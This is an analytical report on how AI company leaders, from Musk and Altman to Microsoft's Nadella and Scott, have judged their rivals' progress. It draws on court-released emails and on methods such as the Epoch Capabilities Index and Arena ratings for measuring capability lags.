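# How accurately AI leaders have judged their rivals' progress, and what the misjudgments caused

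## Who the competitors are and how their private judgments became known

The companies that build the most capable AI systems compete for users, staff, money and computing power, and their leaders have to guess how far along their rivals are. Large investments and release dates have depended on those guesses, some of which look strange today. In December 2018 Elon Musk, a co-founder of the AI lab OpenAI who had left ten months earlier, emailed its leaders that it had a 0% chance of being relevant next to Google "without a dramatic change in execution and resources". Four years later, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT alarmed Google. OpenAI (2024) has since published the email.

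The two events don't quite contradict each other. Musk had made a conditional judgment, meaning a claim about a competitor that holds only if other things stay the same, and they changed when Microsoft put billions of dollars into OpenAI. Many of the judgments AI leaders have made about each other are also conditional.

### The companies and the agencies

*Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) recounts that before ChatGPT, most people in the field considered Google the world leader in AI research. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models. In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London lab that Demis Hassabis co-founded in 2010, for roughly $500 million. DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the world champion at the board game Go. Google had a second research group, Google Brain, which it merged with DeepMind in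 2023, so older emails often list the two separately. Google's current models are called Gemini.

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders included Musk, who gave about $38 million; Sam Altman, now chief executive; Greg Brockman, now president; and Ilya Sutskever, a researcher who came from Google. By May 2026, OpenAI was valued at $852 billion, according to *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI* (Ortutay, 2026).

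Microsoft was an early backer of OpenAI and also sells its own AI products. In 2016 it sold OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million, according to Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026). Confino's *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella* (2024) reports that Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and at least another $10 billion later.

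Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Dario Amodei runs it, its models are called Claude, and Amazon is a major investor. Meta, which owns Facebook, became known for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In 2025 it set up a group called Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang. Musk started xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, in 2023 and has since merged it into his rocket company, SpaceX.

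The Chinese developers most relevant to this report are DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou; the e-commerce group Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models; and two Beijing start-ups, Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Zhipu (GLM). All four have released open-weight models, so outsiders can test them directly, but their leaders' private opinions remain mostly unknown.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small office in the US Commerce Department, tests American and Chinese models. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of advanced chips, so it has to judge what Chinese developers could do with them. Officials also learn about AI companies from other AI companies. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and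 in response Anthropic turned them off for everybody. Sherwood News cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the order was prompted by conversations with the chief executive of Amazon, where researchers had got around some of Fable's restrictions.

The dates below come mostly from OpenAI, Goldman and Ortutay.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2015 | OpenAI launches as a nonprofit |
| February 2018 | Musk leaves OpenAI |
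| 2019 | OpenAI creates a profit-making arm; Microsoft invests $1 billion |
| 2021 | Former OpenAI staff found Anthropic |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | Musk starts xAI |
| December 2023 | Google introduces its first Gemini model |
| March 2024 | OpenAI answers a lawsuit from Musk by publishing his emails |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases its reasoning model R1 |
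| November 2025 | Google releases Gemini 3 |
| 1 December 2025 | Altman declares a "code red" at OpenAI |
| April to May 2026 | Musk's case against OpenAI goes to trial and fails |
| June 2026 | Anthropic turns off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for a time, after a US order |
| July 2026 | Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets |
| August 2026 | Google changes its AI leadership |

### Three meanings of "ahead"

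Someone who calls a company "ahead" in AI may mean it has a better model (a capability lead), more users or revenue (a product lead), or more computing power, money or staff (a resource lead).

In December 2025 no company led on all of these. Google had at least caught up on capability and probably led. Gemini 3, released two weeks earlier, had done so well on tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning about images that Altman told his staff to put other projects off and improve ChatGPT. OpenAI led on product. Goldman gives ChatGPT 800 million weekly users and Gemini 650 million monthly users, and the real gap was wider than those figures suggest, because a monthly count includes people who open an app only once. As for resources, Google could fund its AI from its search profits, whereas OpenAI was counting on raising another $100 billion from investors.

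Even the capability lead was debatable. Altman promised in his memo that within a week OpenAI would release a new model that beat Gemini 3 in its internal tests.

A company can also have one resource and lack another. Microsoft was one of the richest companies in the world in 2019, yet its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, thought it was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning, partly because its data centres weren't suited to the work. When Musk wrote "relevant" in his 2018 email, he could have meant any of the three leads, although he went on to say that OpenAI needed billions per year.

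### Where the evidence comes from

Public statements in interviews, speeches, posts and earnings calls are the easiest evidence to find. Other evidence comes from leaks. Altman's "code red" memo became public through the news site The Information, and ITPro's *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT* reports that the *New York Times* obtained internal memos and audio about Google's reaction to ChatGPT. A leak usually gives outsiders a few sentences of a longer document, and details get lost or misreported. Goldman writes that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, sounded a "code red" in 2022. According to Fortune (2023), Pichai denied having used the phrase, but did not deny that somebody at Google had.

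Journalists and historians then build narratives from interviews and documents, as Sebastian Mallaby does in his book on DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*. Telecomlive's *When Elon Musk told Sam Altman* retells an episode from the book. Retellings can introduce small errors. Confino says ChatGPT was "more than four years away" when a 2019 email was written, but the interval was less than four years. Sherwood News had to correct a story that attributed one Microsoft executive's worst-case scenario to another. These errors are minor in a news story, but they matter to anyone trying to establish who believed what and when.

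The best material comes from two court cases. The older is the US Justice Department's antitrust suit over Google's dominance of internet search, in which a judge ruled against Google in August 2024. Scott's 2019 email, "Thoughts on OpenAI", became public through that case at the end of April 2024, but only because the *New York Times*, Bloomberg and other media organizations had intervened to demand access (OODA Loop, 2024). Large parts of it are still blacked out.

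The richer source is *Musk v. Altman*. Musk sued in early 2024, alleging that OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose by becoming a business. Within a week or so, OpenAI published a blog post that used Musk's emails to argue that he had backed the plan for a for-profit arm (Fortune, 2024). More documents followed in court filings and in a second OpenAI post that December. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Witnesses included Musk, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Semafor wrote that the trial "unearthed embarrassing emails, texts, and diary entries".

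On 18 May a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued after the three-year time limit. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that she also dismissed the claim that Microsoft had aided and abetted OpenAI. Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder (2026).

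So the court never ruled on whether OpenAI had broken a promise, and nobody had asked it to rule on whether anyone's opinion of Google was accurate. Safety also got little attention. The judge told both sides to keep the dangers of AI out of the trial, saying "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (Fortune, 2026). This leaves an unfortunate gap in the evidence on whether fear of a competitor led a company to cut corners on safety.

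### Bias in the record

Lawyers pick exhibits to win cases, and in both of these cases one side gained from documents in which Google looked formidable. The Justice Department argued that products like ChatGPT might have arrived years sooner without Google's monopoly, and an anxious email from a competitor fits that argument. OpenAI's lawyers argued that the company had to restructure to afford the race against Google DeepMind, so old fears of Google helped them too. The emails are still genuine, but there may be plenty of calmer messages from the same years that neither side had any use for.

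OpenAI also had an interest in making Musk look like a poor forecaster. After the verdict, its lawyer, William Savitt, spoke of Musk's "long history of very bad predictions" about the company. OpenAI (2024), the first of the company's two posts, says Musk left in 2018 "saying that our probability of success was 0". The 0% in the December 2018 email was conditional, which is easy to miss in a summary like that one.

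Some of what a litigant leaves out can be recovered from other sources. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* combines the emails OpenAI selected with those in the court filings. It includes Musk's reaction to draft terms for the 2016 computing deal, which would have had OpenAI promote Microsoft's products: "This actually made me feel nauseous." That email suits Musk's side of the story, and OpenAI's December 2024 timeline has no mention of it between the 2015 and 2017 entries. Some redactions have also been lifted over time. In OpenAI's version of the 0% email, humanity's future is in the hands of someone whose name is blacked out. *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), an issue of Internal Tech Emails, a newsletter that reprints documents from public records, includes the same line with the name Demis, meaning Hassabis.

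The order in which documents become public can also mislead. For two years the best-known evidence of Microsoft's early view of OpenAI was Scott's worried email from 2019. Then the trial made public an email thread from 2017 and 2018 in which Microsoft executives doubted that OpenAI was close to any breakthrough. Anyone writing the history in 2025 would have known about Scott's worry but not about the earlier doubts.

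Companies that have stayed out of this kind of lawsuit have disclosed much less. Internal Tech Emails lists Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Tesla among the companies whose documents it holds. OpenAI's share could well grow, since it keeps ending up in court. In July 2026 it was asking a judge to make xAI pay $1 million in legal fees over a trade-secrets case that the court had twice dismissed, and Apple had sued OpenAI on similar grounds days earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*). Very few such documents have come out of Anthropic, and fewer still from DeepSeek or Alibaba. The lack of embarrassing emails is no evidence that their leaders judged competitors better or worse than Musk did.

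Finally, dramatic statements are repeated more often than others. The Verge (2026) put an asterisk beside the exhibits it thought most important, which helps readers but also draws their attention away from the rest. On 31 January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and that line is still making headlines eight years later. Brockman replied the same evening that there was "very large appetite for investments" among the people he had been talking to. He was right, but his reply is rarely quoted. Hindsight also affects which predictions are remembered. Musk's is famous because OpenAI became enormous, and an equally confident dismissal of a lab that later failed would have drawn little attention. Counting the hits and misses in these documents therefore won't give a fair estimate of how often AI leaders are right about each other.

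### Private messages and public boasts

A private message is usually better evidence of belief than a public statement, because an executive who speaks in public is also addressing investors, possible recruits and regulators. The two can differ a lot. In the Microsoft thread, which ran from August 2017 to January 2018, Nadella wrote that, from what Musk was "telling everyone", OpenAI was on the verge of big breakthroughs in AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most of what people can). By the end of January 2018, Musk was warning OpenAI's own leaders of certain failure. He could have believed both things if he thought the breakthroughs were near but only Google could afford to exploit them. Still, on Nadella's account, Musk was giving outsiders only the optimistic view.

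However, private messages are also written for an audience. Musk sent the "certain failure" email while arguing over OpenAI's future, and within days he was pushing for OpenAI to join Tesla, his car company. In August 2017, Altman predicted "major new breakthroughs" to Nadella in a request for about $300 million worth of computing. In February 2023, he texted Musk "You're my hero", a message Fortune (2026) found among the pretrial documents. Altman later testified that he had thought very highly of Musk before they fell out, so the text may have been sincere, but Altman also had reason to be tactful with a rich and unhappy former backer.

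Witnesses can be punished for lying under oath, but they may still have a motive to shade the truth. Musk conceded in his testimony that his AI company, xAI, had a "very small market share" and was "much smaller" than OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Musk calls himself ‘a fool’ on the stand*. A founder would rarely volunteer that to investors, but it was useful to Musk in court because OpenAI was accusing him of suing to hobble a competitor, and xAI's small size made the accusation look weaker.

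Private messages probably deserve the most trust when someone then spent money on the strength of them. Nadella forwarded Scott's email to Microsoft's chief financial officer with the comment that it showed "why I want us to do this", and the company invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI that year. The investment is good evidence that Nadella took the warning seriously, but not that Scott had the size of the gap right. Checking that requires some measure of what Google and OpenAI could do at the time.

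## How to tell whether a judgment about a rival was right

Scott's estimate that Microsoft was "multiple years behind" is easier to check than most because it has a subject, a date and a rough size for the gap. Many of the best-known remarks about competitors lack at least one of these, so readers have to work out what the remarks meant before they can judge whether they were right.

### Pinning down the claim

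Checking a judgment starts with writing out the full claim: who made it, about whom, on what date, in which sense of "ahead", and on what conditions. The next step is to choose a measure that fits that sense. Product and resource leads can be counted directly, but measuring a capability lead requires benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. The error is the difference between the claimed gap and the measured gap on that date, and it has a direction and a size.

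Suppose the head of an AI company had said in May 2026 that open-weight models were a year behind the best closed models, whose developers don't release the trained parameters. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress, estimated that month that the lag was four months. By that estimate, the speaker underestimated the open-weight developers by eight months. Other methods give lags of up to ten months, which would reduce the error to two months, but the speaker would still have underestimated them. If reasonable measures disagree about whether an estimate was too high or too low, they don't show that it was wrong.

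Some claims are too vague to score. In the 2017–18 email thread, Nadella reported talk that OpenAI was on the verge of big breakthroughs in AGI, but that claim had no deadline and no test of what counted as a breakthrough. A claim that a rival will never catch up can be scored only if it turns out to be wrong, because the rival could always catch up later.

Musk's forecast of 0% is hard to check for a different reason. A single success can refute a forecast of 0%, though not one of 10%, but Musk's applied only if OpenAI didn't get billions of dollars, and it got them from Microsoft. We can still check the opinion behind his forecast, which was that Google was already too far ahead for a lab without that kind of money to catch up.

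An estimate can also be sensible, given what the speaker knew, and still be wrong. A lucky guess on poor evidence counts as accurate.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark is a poor measure of progress over several years, because it stops distinguishing the best models once they get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one scale. It currently uses 41, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

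The method comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has one number, its capability. Each benchmark has two, a difficulty and a slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* relates them like this:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how fast the score rises around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, so ARC-AGI separates models in that range much better.

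Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best fit the benchmark results. It uses no other information, such as a model's release date or how much computing went into it. Each model needs at least four scores that are neither very high nor very low, but it doesn't need a score on every benchmark.

The resulting scores have meaning only relative to two models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Epoch AI set at 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, which it set at 150. Scores also change when Epoch AI adds data and refits the index. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 in the figures published in May 2026 and 161.7 in those of 1 September, a difference equal to about two months of progress at the recent pace. Comparisons between models should therefore use scores from the same edition of the index.

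A single number can't describe a model that is strong in one area and weak in others. Epoch AI warns that highly specialized models may get low scores despite being very good at what they do. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* extends the method to four separate skills for much the same reason. The points may also differ in size. Epoch AI treats a rise from 100 to 110 as equal, in theory, to a rise from 140 to 150. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, objects that the spacing comes from the statistical model's assumptions, as it does with IQ. This objection doesn't affect rankings, but it makes calculations that divide one number of points by another less reliable.

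Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and some of Google DeepMind's safety researchers worked on it. This connection is relevant when the index is used to compare Google with other companies, though Epoch AI says the index itself is its independent product.

### The Arena rating and the 2.7% gap

The Arena rating depends on what people like. Anyone can visit the Arena website, formerly called Chatbot Arena, type in a question and vote for the better of two answers without knowing which models wrote them. The names appear after the vote, and Arena's *FAQ* explains that only anonymous votes count towards the ranking. Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. The difference between two ratings gives the chance that one model beats the other:

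chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A's rating − B's rating) / 400))

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning a head-to-head comparison. A 400-point lead gives the higher-rated model odds of about ten to one of winning (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026, *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*).

The most widely repeated Arena figure of 2026 comes from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). In March the best American model, Claude Opus 4.6, was rated 1,503, and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, was rated 1,464. Stanford HAI called the 39-point difference a gap of 2.7%, which is 39 divided by 1,464. The Chinese business outlet Caixin covered the report under the headline *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026).

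The percentage means very little because the scale's zero is arbitrary. Arena multiplies its raw scores by 400 and adds 1,000 to make them look like chess ratings, a step it calls "purely cosmetic". With the same votes, the two models would score 503 and 464 without the added 1,000, a gap of 8.4%. If Arena added 2,000 instead, the gap would be 1.6%. Stanford HAI gives two percentages for a single gap between closed and open-weight models, 3.3% in its highlights and 3.4% in the text, apparently because it divided 49 points by the higher rating in one place and the lower in the other.

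By the formula, a 39-point lead means the American model should win about 56% of comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. GPT-4's 174-point lead over the best open-weight model in May 2023 works out to 73%.

"Near-parity" is a fair description of what voters preferred, but a poor guide to how long a Chinese developer would need to catch up. Somebody choosing a chatbot could reasonably ignore a 56–44 split. But the best American rating had risen by 98 points in the 13 months before March 2026, so the 39-point gap behind that split represented about five months of progress. That isn't far from the average Chinese lag of seven months since 2023 that Epoch AI found on the ECI.

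The votes also have weaknesses. People tend to prefer longer answers with more formatting. Arena corrects for this, and the corrected ranking has been its default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026). Preferences also vary by language. Moondra and colleagues found that xAI's Grok 4 was among the top five models overall but came last of 52 with voters who used Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. Many models with neighbouring ranks are effectively tied, so Arena now publishes the best and worst rank each model could have, given the margins of error.

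Companies can also influence their ratings. Singh, Nan and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Even if all 27 had been equally good, some would have scored higher by luck, and picking the best would have inflated the rating. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. In one experiment, adding Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a smaller developer with models on the leaderboard, and disclosed this conflict of interest. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) argues that rankings built on the Bradley–Terry model can be manipulated even when the organizers run them impartially.

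### Turning a score into months

AI leaders usually talk about leads in months or years, so comparing their claims with scores requires converting the gap between scores into time. One method is to find when the leader last had the score that the follower has now. Another is to divide the gap in points by the number of points the frontier gains in a year.

Epoch AI's May 2026 figures for open-weight models allow both calculations. The look-up method gives an average lag of four months for the best open-weight models between 1 January and 28 May, a little more than the three months Epoch AI had found for 2023 to October 2025. Over the same months, they trailed by an average of 8 points. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, up from 6 points a year before that. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models, which work through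 a problem at length before they answer, that September. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap is a lag of 0.57 years, or about seven months.

So one organization's figures about the same models support both a lag of four months and a lag of seven. Most of the difference comes from how Epoch AI decides that a follower has caught up. Since every score has a margin of error, Epoch AI recalculates the index many times on random resamples of the data. It counts an open-weight model as level with an earlier leader if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of these runs, which is a lenient test. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months.

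On 28 May 2026, for example, the best open-weight model in the data was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, with a score of 151.6. The frontier had passed that score on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so the strict lag was just over six months. But Kimi K2.6's score could plausibly have been anywhere from 148 to 159. If that uncertainty is enough to count it as level with Gemini 3 Pro (153.5) and GPT-5.2 Pro (154.2), the lag is measured from 5 February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, and drops below four months.

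The two methods can also give different answers because progress is uneven. Dividing by 14 assumes that the frontier rises steadily, but it jumps each time a company releases a better model. DeepSeek's R1 came out on 20 January 2025 with a score of 139.7, between the scores of two successive leaders, OpenAI's o1-mini, which reached 136.6 in September 2024, and its o1, which had 142.7 on 17 December. R1 was one month behind counting from when o1 passed its level and four months behind counting from o1-mini, the last leader it beat, while division gives two and a half months.

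Under the look-up method, the follower's lag also wouldn't change if the leader released a far better model tomorrow, because the date on which the leader passed the follower's current level would stay the same. The division method would show a bigger gap at once. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) warns about this. On a different index, Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model at the time was well ahead, at 60 points to 51.

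An executive's claim that a rival is "six months behind" can be judged in two ways unless the executive says whether the lag looks backward or forward. The methods above measure the backward-looking lag, which is the age of the leader's equivalent model. The forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach what the leader has now, so it requires a forecast. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimates both for Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026. The backward-looking lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months by comparison with the nearest leading models and 6.1 months from trend lines. Looking forward, the central estimates for matching Anthropic's Mythos Preview ranged from about 8.6 to 11 months after its release.

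Kimi K3 turned out to be stronger than scaling01's preliminary score of 155.5 suggested. The September edition of the ECI scores it at 157.3, which was 5.2 points behind the leading model on the day Kimi K3 came out. At 14 points a year, that is a lag of 4.4 months. The strict look-up also gives 4.4 months, because the frontier had passed Kimi K3's level on 5 March. The newsletter Interconnects made a similar estimate when the model appeared, that a gap of six to nine months had shrunk to perhaps three to five.

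The choice of tests can affect the measured gap between models more than the way the gap is calculated. *How far behind are open models* uses 17 benchmarks and measures the time between the first closed model to reach a given score and the first open-weight model to do so. In 2026, open-weight models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions aren't publicly available. This is probably because developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily to the public tests, intentionally or not. However, the private figure may be somewhat too high, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score.

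### What the indexes leave out

Both indexes cover only models that outsiders have been able to test, and a company may withhold its best model for months. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, about six weeks before the company announced it. scaling01 puts its ECI score at roughly 161, while the best released model in late February, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, scored 156. If an Anthropic executive had privately claimed a clear lead that week, the claim could have been right even though the public scores put OpenAI ahead. Epoch AI thinks its estimate of the open-weight lag is too low because closed developers are the ones withholding models.

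No good common index exists for 2015 to 2020, the years of Musk's and Scott's emails. The ECI's standard series starts in 2023, although Epoch AI has extended it further back in separate work. The ECI data include GPT-3, from 2020, but give no score for it. Tests from that period mostly covered one skill each, such as recognizing images or answering questions about a short text, so there was no sensible way to combine DeepMind's success at Go with another lab's results in translation.

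The evidence has to come instead from papers, training compute and later products. Papers show who made a discovery first, if the lab chose to publish it. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, shows how large a project a lab could carry out. Epoch AI lists about 3.1 × 10^23 operations for GPT-3 and 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4, nearly 70 times as many. But compute measures only resources, which a lab can waste.

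Later products are the easiest evidence to understand but also the easiest to misuse. ChatGPT's success in 2022 doesn't prove that OpenAI was close to Google in 2018, because Microsoft invested in OpenAI in between. For these early years, it is often possible to tell whether somebody overestimated a rival, and perhaps whether the error was large, but not how many months off they were.

### When a wrong belief caused a decision

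Plenty of wrong estimates probably had no effect on anything. Saying that one of them caused a decision requires four things:

1. A document or recording from before the decision shows that the decision-maker held the belief.
2. The decision-maker gave it as a reason.
3. The belief was wrong.
4. A correct belief would probably have led to a different choice.

The first condition is needed because memory is unreliable, and an executive who testifies in 2026 about having feared Google in 2017 knows how things turned out. The second is weaker than it looks, since people can cite a threatening competitor to justify a budget they wanted anyway. It carries more weight when the reason appears in a private message to someone who could have refused.

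Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI meets both conditions, because Nadella forwarded Scott's email to the chief financial officer as the reason for the deal. The third condition is harder to settle because it depends on how far ahead Google was in 2019, when there was no index.

Altman's "code red" of December 2025 fails the third condition. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 153 on the ECI when OpenAI's best released model had 150, so Altman was right to think that Google had at least caught up. Any effects the reorganization had on OpenAI's other projects didn't result from overestimating Google.

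The fourth condition always involves some guesswork. Whether the error changed the decision matters more than its size. If a company would rush out a product whenever a rival was less than a year behind, mistaking a ten-month lead for a four-month one would make no difference. Evidence that someone would have chosen differently is more convincing if they made a different choice when they believed something else, or if a better-informed colleague argued for another plan at the time. A decision usually fails this condition if there were several reasons for it and each was enough on its own. For example, a company that expects large profits from AI may build the same data centre whether its nearest competitor is two months behind or twelve.

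## What leaders can see of a rival's work, and what distorts their estimates

Executives usually have to judge a rival's work before anyone has measured it. They rely on papers, former employees, gossip and public records, which are often better evidence of how much money a rival has than of how good its models are.

### Papers, demonstrations and released models

For most of the 2010s, the easiest way to follow a competitor was to read its papers. AI labs published a lot, partly because researchers wanted credit for their work, and a good paper explained a method well enough for others to copy it. Google published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher whom Musk had hired away from OpenAI to work at Tesla, warned in a January 2018 email that OpenAI's open research might be helping Google "for free", since Google could easily adopt any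 advance on a much larger scale (quoted in Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*).

Papers can also mislead, because a lab chooses what to publish and when. A new paper may describe year-old work, and failed experiments rarely appear. Companies have also become more secretive about their best models. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the model's size, training data and training compute out of the technical report, partly because of competition. A rival who saw a lab publishing less couldn't tell whether the lab had slowed down or had more results it wanted to keep secret.

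A lab chooses which task to demonstrate, and viewers have to guess how far the ability extends. Microsoft's executives had to make that guess in 2017, when OpenAI's software beat professional players of the video game Dota 2.

A released model is much better evidence, because rivals can run their own tests on it. Some developers also train their own models on its answers, which is called distillation. American companies have accused Chinese developers of doing this. But rivals can learn little from tests about how a developer made a model or what it cost. A low price might mean that the model is cheap to run, or that its developer is willing to lose money. And by the time a developer releases a model, its staff may already have been using the successor for weeks.

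### Hires, contacts and rumour

New employees can bring knowledge that no test would reveal, such as which experiments failed at their old company and what its next model is supposed to do. But this knowledge starts going out of date the day they leave, and trade-secret law limits what they may share. Musk recruited from OpenAI while he was still one of its backers. When he hired Karpathy in June 2017, he wrote that the people at OpenAI would want to kill him, but that it "had to be done". In February 2018, he planned to move three or four more people to Tesla.

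Former employees may also have their new employer's interests in mind. Seven months after leaving OpenAI, Karpathy told Musk that OpenAI was burning cash and couldn't seriously compete with Google on its current funding. He was right that it needed far more money. But the most promising solution he could think of was for OpenAI to attach itself to Tesla, where he now worked and Musk was chief executive. He expected a partnership with another large company to fail, giving Apple and Amazon as examples. Microsoft, which he didn't name in the passages Field quotes, invested $1 billion in OpenAI the next year.

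Musk had another source in Shivon Zilis, an aide who later sat on OpenAI's board. In February 2018, around the time Musk told OpenAI's leaders that he was leaving, she texted him to ask whether she should stay "close and friendly" to OpenAI "to keep info flowing" or start to distance herself. He replied "Close and friendly," then explained his plan to recruit OpenAI's staff. The broadcaster KRDO, in its trial coverage, describes her as a conduit for Musk after he left.

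The published messages contain little information. In April 2018 Zilis told Musk that OpenAI's first funding round would probably come mostly from Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and that Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora, was in line for Musk's seat on the board. In July she described plans for another round and passed on a rumour about DeepMind that she had heard "from both Altman and another friend". Supposedly, some of the people around Hassabis sent each other private messages on Twitter because they didn't trust him not to read their work email, and part of the group met in a London coffee shop without their phones.

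None of the exhibits confirms the rumour, and even if it was true, it didn't show how good DeepMind's models were. Having two sources added little, because both could have heard it from the same person, and one of them ran a competing lab. Musk also heard about both OpenAI and DeepMind from Altman, who wanted his support for OpenAI. In November 2018 Musk told Gabe Newell, co-founder of the games company Valve, that Altman was sending him updates on OpenAI every few weeks, and in March 2019 Altman offered him "some mild Demis updates".

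Zilis seems to have known little about DeepMind's research, but she was sure that it was dangerous. In the February 2018 conversation, she wrote that there was a "very low probability of a good future" unless someone slowed Hassabis down. She offered no technical evidence in the messages that Field describes. She and Musk may have discussed more than the exhibits show, since he suggested that they continue by phone that evening, and lawyers in a case about OpenAI's corporate structure had little reason to pick out messages about research. But nothing in the exhibits indicates that either of them had inside knowledge of what DeepMind's systems could do.

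### Chips, data centres and government tests

A data centre is much harder to hide than a training method. The largest ones need building permits and enormous power connections, they show up in satellite photographs, and publicly traded companies have to report what they spend. Suppliers know even more. In April 2016 Musk asked Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, whether OpenAI could buy an early unit of a new supercomputer. Huang promised OpenAI one of the first, so Nvidia knew what equipment OpenAI was getting before OpenAI's competitors did.

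Figures on data centres and chips are evidence of a lead in resources, and even there they can mislead. Companies announce sites that they never finish, and a finished site may be used to answer customers' questions instead of training new models. Chips rented from a cloud company appear in that company's accounts. Better training methods also get more out of the same hardware, so counting chips alone could easily lead someone to underestimate a company that uses them well. Counting data centres would have overestimated Microsoft in 2019, because it had plenty but they weren't well suited to machine learning.

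Governments can get information that companies can't. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has had agreements since 2024 to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. Other companies see only what the government publishes. For Chinese developers, the center's testers mostly have to rely on models that anyone can download.

Officials get some of their information from companies such as Amazon, so an executive who reads a government's description of a developer may be reading a competitor's opinion.

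### What stays hidden

A rival's unreleased models are the most important thing outsiders can't see. More than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios about models far more powerful than the ones on sale, and about a dispute over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). If companies did that, testing a rival's released models would become a much less reliable way to judge what it had.

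These sources were anonymous, and those worried about safety had a reason to stress how powerful the models were. But rivals can also see public evidence. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. A rival would know from that proof that Anthropic had an extraordinarily good model for mathematics, but not how much computing the model needed or how good it was at other work.

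Secrecy can also lead every company to underestimate the others. Suppose two developers are level and each keeps its newest model to itself for three months. If each compares its own newest model with the other's released one, both will think they are three months ahead. Altman made this kind of comparison in his "code red" memo, when he promised a model that beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's internal tests. Google had already released Gemini 3, and he probably didn't know what unreleased models Google had.

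Even outsiders with unusual access see only part of a lab's work. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staffing. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

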